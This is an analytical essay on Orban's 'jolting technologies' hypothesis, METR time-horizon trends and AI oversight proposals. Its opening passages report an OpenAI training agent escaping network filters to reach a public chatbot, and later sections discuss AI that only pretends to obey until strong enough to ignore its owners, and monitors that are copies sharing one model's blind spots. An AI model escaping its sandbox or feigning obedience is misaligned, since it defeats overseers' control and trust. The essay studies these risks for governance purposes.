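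OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The pause covered the newest models OpenAI meant to release. The company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, but continued smaller-scale training. It said the new security work had come at "great cost" and delayed its research.

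A month later, on 20 September, another agent escaped through a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. The model was in training and was supposed to access only a stored copy of the web. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported. The company resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*.

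So a leading company can stop some of its most valuable work at short notice, despite competition. But the two pauses lasted only about 25 days in total, while the letter asked for at least six months, and no rival had to stop at the same time. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. In June, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported, Anthropic had argued that a pause by one laboratory would mostly change who was in front. It said a meaningful pause needed several well-resourced laboratories and agreed rules for starting and ending it, but nobody has tried such a pause yet.

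The escapes are a problem for premise 4 as well as for OpenAI. The company made a mistake, stopped, repaired its systems and carried on, which is the trial and error that Orban said could not be relied on. It worked because the damage was limited. The second escape came through a different gap only a month after OpenAI announced stricter controls, which is a reason not to expect the damage to be limited every time.

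OpenAI does not intend to stop AI development permanently. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

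## What he proposes: faster oversight and human adaptation

Orban's proposals start from a claim about speed. The word "jolting" in his 2023 statement goes back to *Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2019), an episode of his podcast in which he defined the jolt as the rate at which acceleration changes. His example was a rocket whose engines run at full power all the way up. The rocket gets lighter as it burns fuel, so the same thrust accelerates it more and more.

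Orban then used the word freely, declaring in posts from 2020 that AI, Intel and Elon Musk were all jolting. In one post, he pointed out that the computing power available for AI grew more than 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, when Moore's law, the old rule of thumb for progress in chips, would have given about sevenfold. That is extremely fast, roughly 18 doublings in six years, or one every four months. But if every doubling took the same four months, the pace of doubling stayed constant.

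### What counts as a jolt

Orban (2025), in *Jolting Technologies*, a research paper with the same title as the podcast, turned the idea into a formal hypothesis. Let C(t) be a technology's capability at time t, such as the number of problems it solves in a day. The first derivative, C′, is its speed of improvement, the second, C″, is the acceleration, and the third, C‴, is the jolt. The Jolting Technologies Hypothesis is that AI's jolt is positive. To compare technologies measured in different units, the paper also defines a version without units:

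J_N = (C‴ × C) ÷ (C′ × C″)

The paper calls any growth with a positive third derivative "superexponential". Three simple curves show the trouble with that.

| Capability, t in years | J_N | Time taken by successive doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2^t | 1 | 1 year, 1 year, 1 year |
| t^4, starting at t = 10 | 0.5 | 1.89, 2.25, 2.68 years |
| 1/(10 − t), starting at t = 0 | 3 | 5, 2.5, 1.25 years |

The functions 2^t, t^4 and 1/(10 − t) all have a positive third derivative, so all three are jolting by the paper's definition. But only 1/(10 − t) grows faster than exponentially, and it would reach infinity in year 10. The function 2^t is an ordinary exponential, like money in a savings account at fixed interest, and t^4 grows more slowly than an exponential because each doubling takes longer than the last.

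The paper partly acknowledges this, calling a positive jolt a "necessary but not sufficient condition for decreasing doubling times" and adding that the jolt must also be large compared with the lower derivatives. But in the next paragraph it infers shrinking doubling times from rising acceleration alone. A positive jolt isn't necessary either. The curve 1 + t² has no jolt, yet it doubles after one year and again after another 0.73 years. Doubling times shrink whenever C × C″ is greater than C′ squared, a condition that doesn't involve the third derivative.

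The result also depends on the choice of scale. If the length of task a model can handle doubles every year, task length has a positive jolt, but the number of doublings grows in a straight line and has no jolt.

### Evidence from simulations

Orban generated artificial performance curves, some exponential, some levelling off and some jolting, and tested whether a program could pick out the jolting ones. At low, medium and high noise, the program caught 95%, 92% and 85% of the jolting curves and wrongly flagged 5%, 8% and 15% of the others. The paper doesn't measure the jolt of any real AI system.

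Those are decent scores, but the program's alarms would be less reliable in practice if real jolts are rare. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 technologies are jolting. At high noise, the program would correctly flag 85 of them and wrongly flag 135 of the other 900, so most of its alarms would be false. Third derivatives are also unusually sensitive to noise. The simplest estimate combines four evenly spaced readings, and its typical error is about 4.5 times that of a single reading.

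The paper concludes, with suitable modesty, that validation with real data "remains essential". It also hints that experts keep moving their AGI forecasts earlier because they assumed merely exponential growth. That may be so, but people who underestimated a plain exponential would have to move their forecasts earlier too.

### METR's doubling times

A few days after publishing the paper, Orban (2025) announced in *The Jolting Technologies Hypothesis confirmed in real-time* that the real data was now available from METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI models handle long tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines its measure, the 50% time horizon, as the task length at which a model is expected to succeed half the time, based on how long the task takes a human expert. Most of the tasks are in software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

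*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Orban wrote that the doubling time had now dropped from seven months to four, and that "This is EXACTLY what 'jolting' means." He was wrong, because the four months in the METR post he quoted was the median doubling time for nine other benchmarks, which covered subjects from mathematics to self-driving and had doubling times from 2.5 to 17 months. A difference between the original benchmark and these others doesn't show that progress on the original sped up. The same post had better evidence for him, a remark that the newest models were above the old trend on METR's own tasks.

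Later figures suggest he was right about the direction. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the trend in January with a revised set of tasks. In this one series, growth sped up: the doubling time was 196.5 days over the whole period, 130.8 days counting from 2023, and about 89 days counting from 2024. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling times changed by less than 10%.

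A single increase in the growth rate would produce these numbers just as well as a continuing jolt. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of computing spending and companies can no longer expand it so quickly. A commenter on *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far* expected the fast trend to continue but probably not to speed up again. The commenter thought that easy gains in reinforcement learning remained, but that such gains had already produced the four-month doubling time, so more of them would only sustain it. METR compared an exponential with a hyperbola, the shape of 1/(10 − t), and the exponential fitted much better. However, that test used models released up to March 2025, so it leaves out much of the fast period.

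The unit has a subtler problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the AIs. So going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A doubling time can therefore change depending on which tasks models have reached.

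By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its tasks had become too easy. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's evaluations in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

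The gap looks even wider inside companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections based on METR's measure with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work. For September, at 80% reliability, the projected horizon was 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation, so the exact ratios aren't very reliable, but they are still evidence against Orban's habit of treating one steep curve as the pace of AI in general.

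His case for faster oversight holds even without the jolt, because steady exponential growth is enough to outpace slow regulators. Suppose a regulation takes two years to write. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every seven months, those tasks will be about 11 times as long when the rule takes effect as when work on it began. If the length doubles every four months, they will be 64 times as long, and writing the rule in one year would reduce that to 8 times.

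### Faster oversight

The paper says the core challenge is to minimise the lag between an advance and an effective government response. Orban's *Research & Code Repository* also lists a toy "Governance PID-Lag Model". A PID controller, the kind of mechanism behind a car's cruise control, corrects for the current error, accumulated past errors, and how fast the error is changing. Governments that worked this way would react to the trend as well as to the latest scandal. But unlike cruise control, AI regulators have no agreed target and have to act through companies rather than control the technology directly.

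Orban lists the practical tools in a single sentence and doesn't design any of them. One is continuous monitoring, in which officials would constantly track what the newest models can do so that a sudden gain didn't surprise them. This would help only if somebody had to act on a worrying result, and the paper doesn't set a threshold for requiring action.

A regulatory sandbox lets a company try a product on a limited number of customers while a regulator watches, often with some rules suspended. Officials are less likely to regulate in ignorance, because they see how the product fails before they write the rule. This would suit a mortgage-advice program much better than a powerful agent, where the danger may be that the agent escapes, as OpenAI's did in 2026.

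Sunset clauses make a law expire on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. Orban wants to use them to force a new discussion of rules that may be obsolete, which is sensible in a fast-moving field. But they would also end rules that work. A company that dislikes a safety requirement could get rid of it by keeping the legislature busy until the date passes, without having to persuade anyone to repeal it.

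Rapid response teams would investigate and contain new risks as they appear. They would need powers to do this, such as the right to enter a data centre or order a shutdown, but the paper mentions none. They would also need an incident to respond to, and a machine that behaves well until it is strong enough to ignore its owners would not cause one early enough for the teams to contain it.

Orban endorsed transparency and accountability in the 2023 statement announcing his signature. Transparency would address concealment by letting outsiders know what a company was building, and accountability would address recklessness by holding someone responsible for the damage. He didn't say what companies should disclose, to whom, or what the penalty should be.

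### Human adaptation

Orban is more animated about what ordinary people should do. In *Guest on The Futurists Live*, an April 2024 conversation with the futurist Brett King, he named education and empowerment as the foundations of resilience. He distrusts central decisions, saying governments "often make tragically stupid decisions". He would rather have millions of people work out what suits them, with quick feedback when they get it wrong.

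Orban thinks wide access to AI tools will make this possible. He told King about a 15-year-old in Pakistan who had interviewed him without speaking English. The boy used ChatGPT to spell out his questions phonetically so he could read them aloud. Orban also said he had made a music video in two or three hours, despite having no career in music or film.

Orban repeated the advice in *We Are About to Colonize the Solar System*, a June 2026 interview with the Italian news agency Adnkronos, urging people to get their hands on the technology, experiment and keep learning. He argued that imagination now matters more than capital, because a billionaire doesn't have a better smartphone than anyone else. Later in the interview he dismissed Europe's hope of independence in AI because its investments are two or three orders of magnitude too small. Capital evidently still matters a great deal to those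 who build the models, who also decide what the smartphone can do.

Orban has been more critical of easy answers on jobs than his reputation would suggest. He told King it was "laughably offensive" to expect truck drivers, whose median age he put at 50, to retrain as web developers, and he thought an unconditional basic income could play a significant part. A year later, his paper recommended workforce retraining and social safety nets but did not specify what displaced drivers should train for. He also admitted to King that he gave too little attention to human dignity and purpose compared with technology.

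These measures address unemployment, exclusion and revolt. If optimists ignore people's anguish, he warned, it "will radicalize enough people to stop the progress of human technology". He wants to help people adapt partly so that they won't halt AI.

A comparison he made in the same conversation counts against relying on adaptation. A migrating herd, he said, can walk a little further each year, but it dies if it must cross an ocean to survive. He said AIs are much better than people at surviving that kind of change. If so, people may fall behind even if they adapt as fast as they can. A country full of skilled AI users would also be no safer from a machine with the wrong goal.

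### Alignment as institutional design

Orban comes closest to addressing that last danger in *Ten Years Later*, the retrospective in which he conceded that his assumption about cooperative machines needed more rigour. He says that if he wrote the book today, he would make it a companion volume and treat alignment as a matter of designing institutions, not of "models alone". He would also examine how power arises from deployment and incentives. He notes that organisations are already spreading machine intelligence long before anyone fully understands it.

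He leaves the design to the unwritten book, but the idea is familiar. A bank doesn't need every clerk to be honest, because it requires two signatures on large payments and sends in auditors. An AI company could likewise forbid the team that builds a model from approving its release and require a second system to check the model's actions. This approach works well for a company that has reasons to skip its own tests.

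Orban's proposal deals less well with the models themselves. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% get past both, but if the reviewers are copies of one model with the same blind spots, 10% still get through. An institution can limit the damage from a machine with bad goals only while some of its checks work independently of that machine. His proposal would therefore also need work on the models, which his phrase "models alone" leaves room for.

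### Against a mainstream safety programme

*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, is a good comparison because it starts from the same worry about speed. Orban could accept its call for institutions that can act swiftly, its warning against inflexible laws, and its proposal to spare small, predictable models from heavy bureaucracy.

Orban differs from Bengio and colleagues on who has to show that a system is safe. Under Orban's tools, a company goes ahead unless a monitor detects a problem. Bengio and colleagues want regulators to test advanced systems before deployment for abilities such as copying themselves, breaking into computers or making pandemic pathogens widely accessible. They also want developers to be legally liable for harms they could have foreseen and prevented, and governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally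 capable models. Licensing would put the burden on the developer, because developing such a model without a licence would be illegal.

Orban's paper doesn't specify anything that would trigger a halt. Bengio and colleagues say governments must be prepared to pause development in response to "worrying capabilities" until protections are ready. Because that phrase is also vague, they ask companies to make if-then commitments, in which a company promises to take a particular safety measure if a model shows a particular dangerous ability, and outsiders scrutinise the promise. Three years later, Anthropic still saw a need for agreed rules on pausing, and OpenAI paused only after escapes had occurred.

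The difference is widest when a model's goals are wrong. Bengio and colleagues write that "no one currently knows how to reliably align AI behavior with complex values", and they doubt that greater capability alone will solve some of the problems. They ask companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, including research on how to examine models' inner workings and detect when models only pretend to obey. Until protections are adequate, they argue, governments should be able to restrict access to the most dangerous systems and require security that can withstand state hackers.

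Altman and Brockman's OpenAI essay of November 2026 adds another approach, which is to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit could help even if alignment failed, because people can still correct a machine that is less capable than they are. Orban's paper says only that sudden gains in capability are a safety problem if alignment and control don't keep pace.

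### Does speed favour restriction?

If progress really were jolting, the case for deciding on restrictions early would be stronger. Regulators might plan to act when capability reaches a quarter of the dangerous level. On the earlier curve, 1/(10 − t), if danger begins at 0.8, capability reaches the warning mark of 0.2 in year 5, which leaves them 3.75 years to respond. If danger begins at 3.2, capability reaches the warning mark of 0.8 in year 8.75, which leaves them a little over 11 months. A rapid response team that starts planning only at the warning mark might manage in the first case, but in the second it needs rules that are already written.

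The argument for optimism that Orban gave Adnkronos does not answer this. He said that an optimist who is right makes things better for everyone and a pessimist who is right makes them worse, so we might as well be optimists. The argument omits the optimist who is wrong. That omission is fairly harmless in business, because modern societies let people fail without sending them to debtors' prison, which Orban praises. It matters much more when civilisation is at risk, since, as Orban wrote in 2023, there are no spare civilisations.

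He has a better answer, though he has never set it out in one place. Restrictions lag behind AI as other rules do, so the faster AI moves, the more likely officials are to restrict the wrong thing. He told Adnkronos that a nation that slows down alone becomes poorer and doesn't regain its old stability. Delay also postpones cures for diseases that are killing people now. He told King that people can let "our theories die instead of us" by forecasting and modelling their mistakes before they make them. On this view, governments should learn faster and let AI development continue.

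This is a good argument against broad, permanent rules and against one country stopping alone. It is much weaker against a narrow test that a model must pass before release, because regulators can update such a test as often as they like. The appeal to theories supports this kind of test, since testing is an easy way to find out that a theory about a model was wrong. The remedy for one country stopping alone is for several to agree. Orban's paper calls international cooperation critical but doesn't specify what the countries should agree to do.
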